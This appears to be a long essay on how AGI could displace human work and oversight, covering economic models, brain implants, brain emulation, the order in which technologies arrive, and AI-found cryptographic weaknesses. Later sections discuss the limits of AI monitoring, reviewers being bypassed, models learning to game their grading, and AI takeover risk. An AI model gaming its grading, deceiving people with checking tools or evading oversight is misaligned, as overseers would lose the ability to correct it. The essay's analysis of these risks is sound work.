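Restrepo distinguishes two kinds of work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, has to grow with the economy, or its price rises without limit. Supplementary work, which might include hospitality, crafts and live performances, can stay at its present level without holding back growth.

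Companies would eventually automate all bottleneck work. If some kind of it were left to people alone, its supply would stay fixed while AI produced more and more of everything else. The work would become so valuable that it would be worth using computing power to do more of it. People could still do bottleneck work alongside AI, and they might keep some supplementary work to themselves.

If all work is bottleneck work, output eventually follows a simple formula:

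Y = A × (Q + H)

- **Y** is output.
- **Q** is the available computing power.
- **H** is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers.
- **A** is the output from each unit of computing power.

The plus sign means that the economy could run without people. If they all left, output would fall by a fraction H ÷ (Q + H), which is also labour's share of income. This share approaches zero as computing power grows.

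Restrepo gives rough figures that show how quickly this could happen. The world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and a human brain is estimated to perform 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would therefore have 80,000 to 8 million times today's computing power. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales recently have, computers would match the combined power of human brains in about 12 to 17 years. Ten years later, human work would account for about 0.01% of output.

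Replacing a worker might take much more computing power than a brain uses, especially for physical work. Even if it took a thousand times as much, catching up would take only seven or eight more years. The formula applies only once AI can do all bottleneck work, so these figures are not a forecast of when that will happen.

Wages would not fall to zero, because work done by people would still free computing power for other uses. Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because workers could otherwise form a separate economy without AGI and produce as much as they used to. This argument assumes that they could still get land, energy and other resources. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if workers have to compete with the AI economy for these resources, but expects AGI to increase the supply.

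Some workers could lose even if total wages rose. If a shortage of computing power limits automation, AI takes over tasks gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If AI's abilities limit it instead, each breakthrough can automate a task all at once. Workers with no other task available then take a sudden pay cut, while people whose skills AI still lacks may earn unusually high wages for a time.

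Research works in much the same way in the model. Once AI can do all scientific work, human and AI research effort add together, and technology grows at the growth rate of computing power divided by β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If scientists supplied 1% of research effort and β were 3.1, losing them would eventually leave technology only about 0.3% less advanced. Restrepo finds no runaway growth, but he assumes that computing power grows at a fixed rate, which leaves out feedback loops in which AI could speed up its own supply.

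### Having a job and having a say

Restrepo assumes that AI systems need no human guidance, so his model does not address who would decide what they do. People could keep control after AI had taken over their work, just as retired voters still have a say in how their country is run. They could also lose control while they still had jobs, like a factory worker who follows an AI system's instructions all day.

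There may be good reasons to keep people involved even if they slow the work down. Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, because developers are not certain that its aims match theirs. On this view, people should stay in AI research to keep control of it.

This control could slow research. Suppose AI completes a round of research in a day and people take six days to review it. Ten rounds then take 70 days instead of ten. If people review only the tenth round, the total falls to 16 days, but the first nine go unreviewed. A company that skipped every review would finish in ten days, so competition could make oversight hard to maintain unless everyone had to follow the same rules.

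People also need to understand work well enough to judge it, or their approval is a formality and they have little influence. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further checks, and about 50 of those records go to human reviewers. This may be a sensible use of the reviewers' time, but it makes human oversight depend on the monitors selecting the right 50.

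Workers now have some power because others need their work. Restrepo notes that the economy would collapse if half of them stopped working, whereas after AGI "we would not be missed". Strikes would then achieve little, and people's influence would have to come from laws, ownership and technical control over AI. Kulveit and Hadshar expect many of the key decisions about AI to be made during joint periods, when people with AI can do more than before. They warn that it may be too late to change course once AI is clearly more powerful than people.

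## Whether people could be enhanced fast enough to keep up

People contribute less and less during a joint period because AI improves while they stay the same. Enhancement might change that by raising human mental ability through drugs, genetics, brain implants or running a copy of a brain on a computer. AGI could speed up neuroscience, which could produce ways to enhance people, and enhanced people could understand AGI better and direct it for longer. This feedback loop would help only if enhancement arrived before people lost control.

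### The argument for merging

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued in *The Merge* (2017) that joining with machines is probably the best outcome people can hope for. He reasoned that two species will come into conflict if both want to dominate the planet and only one can, so everyone should be on one team. Otherwise, he guessed, people will be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing more to do.

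Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, is more concerned with how fast people can communicate. *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer* (Ma, 2024) reports his argument that people communicate at a few bits per second and AI at terabits per second, so an AI would get bored waiting for them. The blogger Beren also thinks the main obstacle is the capacity of the connection between brain and computer. Beren expects brains and artificial neural networks to represent information so similarly that fairly simple software could translate between them.

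The 2023 forum essay *We have to Upgrade* estimates that people could upgrade their minds in about 15 years but would lose control of AI in about six, with AGI arriving in three or four years and control being lost two or three years later. If the 15 years assume today's pace of research, about 11.5 years of work would remain when AGI arrived, with about 2.5 years to do it in. By the arrival-date formula, enhancement research after that would have to go about 4.6 times faster than today to finish before people lost control.

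That is less than the tenfold speed-up Amodei expects in biology, but 15 years may be far too optimistic. One commenter gave that estimate essentially no chance and thought 30 years possible only with radical breakthroughs. A 30-year estimate would require a speed-up of more than tenfold. Another commenter, who had left a neuroscience PhD, put substantial enhancement 50 to 75 years away, partly because academic institutions favour curing diseases over raising ability above normal.

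A high speed-up factor also can't shorten serial time. If the essay's dates are right, a fixed delay of more than about two and a half years after AGI would make enhancement too late, however fast the rest of the work went. The length of this delay differs greatly between routes to enhancement.

### Brain–computer interfaces

A brain–computer interface turns signals from the brain into commands for a machine. *The Merge*, Vance's article in LIFE magazine, describes the January 2024 operation on Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down. A surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Arbaugh can now move a cursor by thinking about where it should go.

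More than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's studies. In November 2026, US regulators approved the company's first pivotal trial, the kind of study that can support an application to sell a device. The trial is for people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that regulators have not approved the implant for general use.

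Another implant, from the University of California, Davis, has let a patient with ALS speak with 99% accuracy. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that the patient used it independently for two years and works full time. The implant restores an ability that most people already have, so it is not evidence that an implant could make a healthy person think better.

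Faster communication with computers might not let people keep up with AGI. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2024 *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk suggests that brain implants might reach a megabit per second in five years. A 100,000-word book contains about five megabits of text, so such an implant could transmit it in about five seconds, but a person who reads 250 words a minute would still need almost seven hours to take it in. By Musk's figures, AI would also still communicate about a million times faster than a person with the implant.

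Beren hopes that interfaces will eventually let people download skills and knowledge instead of reading. But a commenter on *We have to Upgrade* argues that large gains would be hard to achieve in adults, because much of the variation in human ability arises while the brain is first developing.

AGI could help interpret brain signals and design better devices. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes a plan to do this with today's AI. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, is developing brain-computer interfaces with much higher capacity, and OpenAI will supply AI models to speed up its research. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) reports that the company raised about $250 million in its first funding round. The first step of the loop is therefore already funded, though by investors with a commercial interest in its success.

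AGI could not make an implant's long-term effects appear sooner. *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026), from the news digest AiSeek, reports that Neuralink's trial will follow patients for 24 months. Musk has said the company might offer implants to healthy people once thousands of patients have used them safely for years. Even one such trial in patients followed by another in healthy volunteers would take about four years. Neuralink could shorten this somewhat by giving patients better-than-normal abilities from the start, which Musk says it plans to do.

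A device worn outside the head would avoid surgery. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, describes work at the company Conduit on a headband that would turn thoughts into text. Signal quality is the difficulty, because established non-invasive methods cannot distinguish individual neurons (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*). AI might still infer a lot from blurred signals, as Conduit hopes, but much of the resulting text could then be the AI's guess about what the person meant.

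### Genetic enhancement

Thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence, most of them very slightly. Parents who use IVF could choose among embryos based on predictions from these variants, or doctors might one day edit many variants in a single embryo. AGI could improve the predictions and design safer editing tools.

AGI could not make children grow up faster, so even if a perfect enhancement method were ready on the day AGI arrived, the first people to benefit would reach adulthood about two decades later. If AI research effort doubled each year, it would be about a million times greater by then. Implants for children would face the same delay. *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligent AI, wants to wait to have children until Neuralink or something similar can augment their intelligence.

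Gene therapy for adults would avoid the wait if it worked. Commenters on *We have to Upgrade* point to methods that use ultrasound to help genes pass from the blood into the brain, but they disagree about whether changing an adult's genes could raise intelligence at all. One suggests starting with variants that let people sleep less. Needing six hours of sleep instead of eight would give someone an eighth more waking time. That gain would be useful but tiny compared with AI effort that at least doubles every year.

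### Running a brain on a computer

An emulation is a computer model that behaves like a particular brain because it reproduces what happens inside that brain. Zanichelli and colleagues contrast this with an AI model trained on someone's diary. The diary model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

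To build a model of a brain, researchers need to record how neurons behave in living brains and map the connections between them. Mapping every connection currently destroys the brain, because scientists have to cut it up to see the synapses, the junctions between neurons. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and about 170 trillion synapses.

Researchers are still far from emulating a human brain. They have mapped the wiring of the fruit fly's brain, and simplified models have reproduced some behaviours of the worm *C. elegans*. But nobody has emulated the worm faithfully, even though it has only about 300 neurons and scientists have known its wiring for nearly four decades. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier. It suggests that emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, could arrive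 within the decade. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away.

AGI could remove some of the largest costs of mapping brains. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for people to correct the traced connections. If AI did all the correcting at negligible cost, the total would fall by at least 95%. But imaging would still take 20 electron microscopes about five years, unless researchers bought more of them or used a faster method.

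*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo whose author made many of its estimates with help from Claude, considers how long human emulation would take after AGI arrived:

| Stage | Months | Why AGI could not make it instant |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how neurons respond and change | 3–12 | Each batch of neurons takes one to three months to mature in the laboratory |
| Testing the method on mice | 2–4 | Researchers must scan a brain, emulate it and compare its behaviour with the animal's |
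| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 | Preparing the tissue takes weeks, and imaging takes many microscopes |

The stages must happen one after another, so together they take 7 to 20 months. Emulation may be the most distant route at today's pace of research, but it could be the fastest after AGI because its fixed delays are shorter than the time needed for implant trials or for a child to grow up.

The estimate for scanning assumes that the microscopes already exist. By the memo's figures, a one-year scan would need about 16,000 of them, so a three-month scan would need about 64,000. Manufacturers now make only a few hundred comparable instruments a year. At that rate, building 64,000 would take more than a century, so factories would have to expand enormously before the scan could start. Robots could help, but the expansion might take longer than the scan.

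Testing could also take longer than the table implies. Most current models keep the strength of every connection fixed, so they can't learn or form new memories. If an emulation's learning rules were slightly wrong, it might seem normal at first and then gradually develop a different personality, as a person might after taking a drug for a long time. Researchers might have to watch it for months before trusting its judgement.

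### Digital people

In *The Most Important Century*, Karnofsky calls people who exist as software "digital people". A digital version of a person would think and feel as that person did, but could be copied, paused or run at a different speed. Karnofsky argues that digital people could cause explosive growth, because their population could grow as fast as the supply of computers to run them. For the same reason, they could keep human judgement involved in technological development when biological people were too few or too slow.

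In the earlier example of human oversight, ten rounds of research take 70 days because a person needs six days to review each day of AI work. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that an emulation could run up to about five times as fast as a biological brain. At that speed, each review would take just over a day, and ten rounds would take 22 days. Several copies of the reviewer could divide the work and finish sooner.

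The memo estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips and cost about $40,000 an hour, so each of these reviews would cost a little over $1 million. The same chips could instead run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model, so an emulation would be a very poor bargain for ordinary work. But a company that spends billions on an AI system might well pay $12 million for ten careful human reviews of it, if it trusted the emulation more than it trusted other AI systems.

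The memo gives two reasons to doubt that an emulated person would deserve more trust than an AI system. Developers can inspect and test AI systems far more thoroughly than they can a person, and a trustworthy person might not remain so after being emulated in software. An emulation would have the advantage of starting with human values, which matters most if developers have failed to give AI good values by other means.

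### How fast each side grows

A biological brain stays about the same size and speed, while AI research effort might grow fivefold a year even in the cautious case described earlier. A single enhancement, however large, would raise human ability only once. The table shows how long AI research effort would take to grow by the same factor.

| Enhancement multiplies people's research ability by | If AI effort grows fivefold a year | If AI effort grows 25-fold a year |
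|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 3 months |
| 10 | 17 months | 9 months |
| 100 | 34 months | 17 months |

To keep pace permanently, people would need a new enhancement every few months. Implants that need two years of follow-up could not meet that schedule. Altman wrote in a later blog post, quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*, that "the merge happens slowly". If so, AI would pull further ahead for as long as its growth continued.

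Digital people would do better because they would run on the same kind of chips as AI. If the world made twice as many chips, it could run twice as many of both, so the ratio between them would depend on efficiency. In the cautious case, AI becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year. If digital people did not become more efficient, their effort relative to AI's would fall by 60% a year, to about 1% of its starting level after five years. Developers could make digital people more efficient by simplifying the emulations, but each simplification would risk making them less like the people they were copied from.

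However, people can direct far more work than they could do themselves. A ten-member board may oversee a company with 100,000 employees. Enhancement could be worthwhile if it helped people understand AGI's proposals, even if they did a negligible share of the research. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* similarly argues that the available enhancements would let people keep up with AGI for only weeks or months, so they would be valuable mainly for improving early decisions, such as how to align the first AGI systems. The commenter also suggests that brain interfaces might let the leaders of the United States and China verify each other's honesty about an AGI treaty.

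### Whether the person still adds anything

A person joined to an AI could end up like a chess player who overrules a much stronger program. The same commenter argues that such combinations become "basically AI systems" if the AI part keeps improving and the human part does not.

Altman argues that the merge has already begun, citing phones that tell people what to do, social media feeds that determine how they feel and search engines that decide what they think. In all these examples, software steers the person. Altman wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", according to The Nation (2026). A closer connection to AI would serve that aim only if the person's own judgement continued to affect what the AI did.

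Bashkansky imagines a morning in 2027 when someone wearing Conduit's headband looks at a graph and feels vaguely confused, and the software turns the feeling into detailed instructions for an AI agent. Later, the wearer briefly thinks about a lunch meeting, and the agent decides to update a graph for it. Bashkansky presents this as AI becoming a natural extension of the person. But the AI has supplied much of the content of the instructions, and a wearer who approves of the results may not notice when the results stop matching what the wearer wanted.

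A direct connection also creates a security risk. People would most need help controlling an AGI they did not trust, but it would be reckless to let that AGI read from and write to their brains through an implant. If they did trust it, ordinary speech might be enough, because the AGI would be very good at understanding what they meant.

### Whether brain research would produce other AI first

Bostrom uses the term "technology coupling" for cases in which developing one technology makes another likely to follow soon. Brain emulation may be such a case, because researchers might learn how parts of the brain work long before they could copy a whole person. They could use that knowledge to build brain-like AI, which need not share any human values. A project meant to keep people in charge could then hasten the arrival of AI they couldn't control.

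The danger appears small at current levels of funding. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that investing $100 million in emulation before AGI would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. The same investment would bring human emulation forward by only about nine days, because AGI would soon do most of the same research better.

The worry weakens further once AGI exists, because AI could already do essentially all cognitive work. Brain research might still suggest ways to make AI more efficient, but AI companies would have many other ways to improve it. The main difficulty for emulation would then be that it arrives a year or more after AGI, and AI effort could grow at least fivefold in that time.

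### Who would be enhanced

Enhancement might reach too few people to keep humanity as a whole in charge. The memo uses a forecast that the world would have AI chips equivalent to about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If each emulation needed the equivalent of 20,000 H100s, all those chips could run only 2,000 emulations, or one for every four million people. Brain surgery is also hard to provide to many people quickly, although robots could do more of it and prices would probably fall.

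Altman hopes for a single team whose members all care about one another's well-being. If only a few people could merge with AI, there would be enhanced people, unenhanced people and AI, each with its own interests. Beren warns that, in the long run, it may make little difference to ordinary people whether they compete with AI or with other people's enhanced descendants. According to *We have to Upgrade*, cruel people could do far more harm with AI that obeyed them, so enhancement would have to make people wiser as well as more intelligent.

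Digital people could be easy to dominate. Karnofsky points out that whoever controlled their virtual environment could control much of their lives. If a company owned the computers that its emulated reviewers ran on, it could pause a reviewer who objected to its plans and continue with a copy that agreed. The reviewers would still be human in the sense that mattered to Karnofsky, but their approval would no longer be an independent check on the company or its AI.

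## How the order in which technologies arrive could decide between collaboration and replacement

Enhancement may come too late for people to match AGI, but they may not need to match it in order to direct it. Good tools could help ordinary people understand what AGI proposes and decide whether to accept it. Other technologies, such as capable robots, would remove reasons to involve people at all. The argument that the order of arrival matters has four steps:

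1. AGI speeds up some technologies more than others.
2. Some technologies increase what people can contribute or check, while others let the work go on without them.
3. Whatever arrives first shapes laws, companies and habits at a time when people still have leverage, because others need their work or their consent.
4. The pace and order of technology therefore affect whether people collaborate with AGI or lose their place to it.

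### How a ten-year lead could shrink or disappear

Unequal acceleration is the best-supported step, because fields differ so much in how long they have to wait for experiments and equipment. Suppose tools that let people check AI's work would take 20 years to develop at today's pace of research, and robots that can do most physical work would take 30. If AGI arrives in year 10, the formula for arrival dates gives these results:

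| Speed-up after AGI | Checking tools arrive | Robots arrive | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 20 | Year 30 | Tools, by 10 years |
| Both 10 times faster | Year 11 | Year 12 | Tools, by 1 year |
| Tools 10 times, robots 3 times | Year 11 | Year 16.7 | Tools, by 5 years and 8 months |
| Tools 3 times, robots 10 times | Year 13.3 | Year 12 | Robots, by 16 months |

Pace can matter even if technologies arrive in a favourable order. Suppose the checking tools would arrive ten years before the robots, and legislators need three years to write rules that rely on those tools. The rules would be ready seven years before the robots arrive. If both fields speed up tenfold, the tools arrive only one year before the robots. Legislators who still need three years would then finish two years after the robots arrive.

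AGI may well speed up the development of checking tools more than that of robots, since software needs no factories. But people also have to learn how to use the tools and when to trust them, and AGI cannot easily shorten the time this takes.

### Why human decisions would fall behind

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, and the naval officer Vasili Arkhipov would have less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo. Nuclear close calls would happen more than once a year on average.

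The compressed century exaggerates how much faster a crisis would unfold. Faster research would not make ships sail or diplomats talk ten times faster, so a crisis might still last 13 days. But new problems would come up more often. In the compressed century, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. At ten times today's pace, a parliament that takes two years to regulate a new technology would face 20 years' worth of further inventions before it finished.

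MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligent advisers might help leaders significantly. Leaders would still need time to consider the advice, and elections, court cases and treaty talks follow their own schedules. Societies would also learn from their mistakes far too slowly to keep up with technologies sped up by AGI, because that learning happens over a lifetime, as when a generation that has lived through a war tries to prevent another.

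### Tools that help people delegate

One feedback loop could strengthen collaboration. AI builds better tools for explaining its work, checking it and helping people reach agreements. With these tools, people can give AI more work without losing track of it. Some of that work is research, and people who understand the research can direct part of it towards still better tools.

Researchers can already use AI to check cryptographic methods for weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found this way. One weakens HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other works on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

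In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that the HAWK attack is easy to check. It takes a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers secret keys. The AES result is a subtler improvement. A computer can check a formal proof of such a result, but experts often still have to judge whether the theorem proved is the one intended.

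A checking tool can let an expert judge one statement instead of following a long proof. A proposed law or military strategy is harder to test, so people would have to rely more on explanations. If the same AI system wrote the proposal and the explanation, both could be wrong or misleading. Without an independent check, better explanations might make people more confident without making them better informed.

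Competition could also weaken the loop. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, argues that people will probably compete with human–AI teams before they compete with independent AI agents. Some of these teams might outperform people working alone even though their work no longer reflects human values. If such teams took over important work, people would have less influence over the results, even with a person on every team.

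Tools for reaching agreements might be especially valuable, because rivals who can verify each other's promises have less reason to race. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building AI tools for reasoning, deal-making and advice now, so that people are already using them widely when an intelligence explosion begins.

### Robots, chips and bargaining power

Another loop leads towards replacement. AGI designs better robots and chips, which take over more tasks. As fewer tasks depend on people, companies and governments have less to fear from strikes and less need for workers' taxes or military service. People then have less power to demand a share of the output or limits on automation. Owners can therefore reinvest more in robots and chips, which take over still more tasks.

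Binder applies this reasoning to states, warning that "full automation could make every state a petrostate". Governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and he argues that this need has supported political accountability. Rulers who live on oil revenue depend less on their people and often ignore them.

Norway's history suggests that the order of events matters. Norway was a stable democracy before it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. Its voters and courts could decide how to use the oil money because they already had power when it arrived. Norway is an imperfect test, though, because its government still needs citizens to work and pay taxes.

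*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry to society as a whole and argues that people could lose their influence gradually, without any AI system seizing power. People have some explicit control, such as through voting and choosing what to buy, and implicit influence because economies, governments and cultures cannot function without them. Both weaken as AI replaces human work and thinking.

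*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarises what this would mean in three areas. In the economy, people lose their jobs and their part in decisions. In culture, AI-generated content changes what people believe and value, possibly by exploiting their weaknesses. In politics, AI runs an effective state that gives citizens no real say. Each change could make the others worse. For example, a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have reason to favour them over voters, and the companies could pay for media that made this seem normal.

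According to *Why do we need social singularity?*, accounts like this one assume that technological progress continues without interruption. People who lost their jobs could use their votes or a general strike to stop that progress, but they would have to act while the economy still needed enough of them.

Ownership could also break the loop. Pensioners keep their income and votes although nobody needs their labour, and citizens who owned shares in the robot economy might do the same. But today's pensioners live in countries that still depend on other citizens. A law giving everyone a share would be easier to pass before people lost their bargaining power. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly think that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion.

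### Weapons and rivals that leave no time to decide

In a third loop, people lose their role because they are slower than AI, even where their judgement is better. AGI speeds up weapons development, and faster weapons leave less time to respond, so armed forces let AI make more decisions. Their rivals do the same to avoid falling behind, and both sides invest in still faster weapons.

Suppose a government needs five minutes to approve a response to an attack. If the attack takes 20 minutes to arrive, waiting for human approval does little harm. If it takes two minutes, approval comes too late, and a government that insists on it is at a disadvantage. An AI system could therefore replace a general because it is faster, even if its judgment is no better.

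The fear of falling behind would be reasonable. Binder calculates that if physical output, including weapons, doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival. If output doubled every ten years, the same lead would let it produce only about 15% more.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could decrease so subtly that nobody notices until people have given up their authority. It suggests developing ways to track human control over time, so that researchers could spot the decline before its worst effects occur.

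Agreements could slow this loop. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even with people in control, leaders might depend on warnings and analysis from AI, and neither country could easily verify what software the other used. Better verification tools would help most if they arrived before the fastest weapons.

### Choosing the order deliberately

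Kulveit and Hadshar describe how the order in which AI transforms different areas could lead to very different worlds. If AI improves human coordination and manufacturing first, people might use fairly limited AI systems to negotiate restrictions on the power of later ones. A coalition might even become strong enough to enforce safety rules. If AI transforms culture and AI research first, new ideologies could spread quickly and might lead governments to nationalise AI companies, or persuade people that it is virtuous to hand power to AI.

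They suggest automating coordination faster than abilities that bring power, or automating AI alignment research faster than AI research in general. They doubt anyone could predict the actual order, so they also want people to become very good at correcting course.

Bostrom calls this kind of steering differential technological development, which means deliberately speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. He reasons that if research continues, people will eventually develop most of the important technologies that are possible. So they may have more influence over when a technology arrives than over whether it does.

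The best order can be hard to judge. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers whether nanotechnology or superintelligence should come first. Suppose each has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but a safe superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, people face both risks, for a combined risk of 19%. If superintelligence comes first, they face only 10%. But if developing superintelligence first left less time to prepare and raised its risk to 25%, developing nanotechnology first would be safer.

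In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed speeding up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as air filters that limit pandemics and software that is hard to hack. People with different aims can all use such protection, so nobody has to decide whose aims deserve it.

Many technologies help both attackers and defenders. An AI system that finds software flaws can help a hospital repair them or a criminal exploit them, so it matters who gets it first. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Their letter said there was a "limited window" to strengthen defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

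### AI and encryption in late 2026

Encryption protects bank payments and private messages. Much of it relies on very hard mathematical problems, such as finding the prime factors of a huge number. Powerful quantum computers could solve some of these, so cryptographers developed post-quantum methods that rely on different problems. NIST, the US standards agency, published its first post-quantum standards in 2024.

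AI then exposed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found them separately while testing unreleased models, and the companies disclosed the findings in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government bodies had also seen no "immediate and widespread threat".

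In this case, the defence came before the attack, but most people had not yet adopted it. A June order, described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), requires federal agencies to switch their high-value systems to it by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that agencies have until 2035 to finish. After the discoveries, Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

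Switching sooner also helps protect messages from attackers who record them now to decrypt later, which the NSA says adversaries are already doing. Suppose medical records must stay secret for ten years after they are sent. If a hospital switches at the end of 2030, its last vulnerable records must stay secret until the end of 2040. If it switches in mid-2027, they must stay secret only until mid-2037, so attackers have three and a half years less to find a way to decrypt them.

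The government may also have tried to slow the research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. It also reports that the Trump administration asked them to pause, though it was unclear whether all of them did. One fear was that China might steal the work. Two days later, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The joint statement mentions no pause, though the companies restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

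Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues for careful disclosure but against slower research. Nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies, so a pause would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

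Two companies found weaknesses separately, so others probably could too, which supports Goldwasser's argument. A pause might still delay an attack if adversaries were likely to steal the results. But defenders would also learn later which systems to replace first, and the extra time would help only if people used it to switch.

Willison (2026) quotes Green's view that this is an ideal moment for AI to become good at code-breaking, because the world is already changing its cryptographic standards and can learn which new methods to trust. This assumes that some mathematical problems will remain too hard for AI to solve. Matishak and Martin report that a separate Anthropic result from November had no practical effect on current systems but lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum methods.

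Post-quantum cryptography shows that people can sometimes influence the order in which technologies arrive. NIST asked for proposals in 2016, long before anyone had a quantum computer that could break widely used encryption. But the standards took eight years to publish, and the threat was unusually easy to foresee. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the ability to switch between methods as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any single one. Similarly, institutions that can adapt may be more useful than a plan that depends on technologies arriving in a particular order.

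### What might matter more than order

AGI's own aims may matter more than which other technologies it develops first. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The concern is that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

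This warning is only an expert's judgement, but if Christiano is right about the timing, many protective technologies would arrive too late. Even the 2030 deadline for replacing vulnerable encryption falls after the three years. An AI system trying to take over could also use checking tools to deceive people. It may then matter most whether alignment research succeeds before AI becomes powerful enough to resist correction.

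The choices of AGI's owners could also matter more than the order in which technologies arrive. A company or government that wanted to keep people involved could do so even after robots had made their labour unnecessary, while one that wanted to exclude them could withhold the best tools for checking and negotiation. Pace still matters, because it determines how far ahead an owner can get before others respond.

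Laws could reserve some decisions for people however capable AI becomes, for instance by requiring judges and company directors to be human. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people can keep formal authority after losing real influence. An official who has to approve 480 AI proposals in an eight-hour day has one minute for each, and could sign them all while understanding very few. The paper treats the loss of influence as permanent only if people also lose every realistic way to regain it. Laws that keep decisions reversible may therefore protect people better than laws that only require a person's signature.

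Slow adoption might give everyone time to adjust, as those who see AI as a normal technology expect. It would delay the loss of jobs and bargaining power, but it would also delay protection against attacks, since defenders have to update every important system while an attacker may need only one working method.

Slow progress does not guarantee gradual replacement, either. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model in which steady improvement in AI can have gradual or sudden effects. In one case, companies combine people with AI and reduce the human share little by little. In the other, some companies employ only people and others use only AI, and the all-human companies can all disappear once AI production becomes cheaper. Their employees might see little reason to demand new laws until they had lost their jobs.
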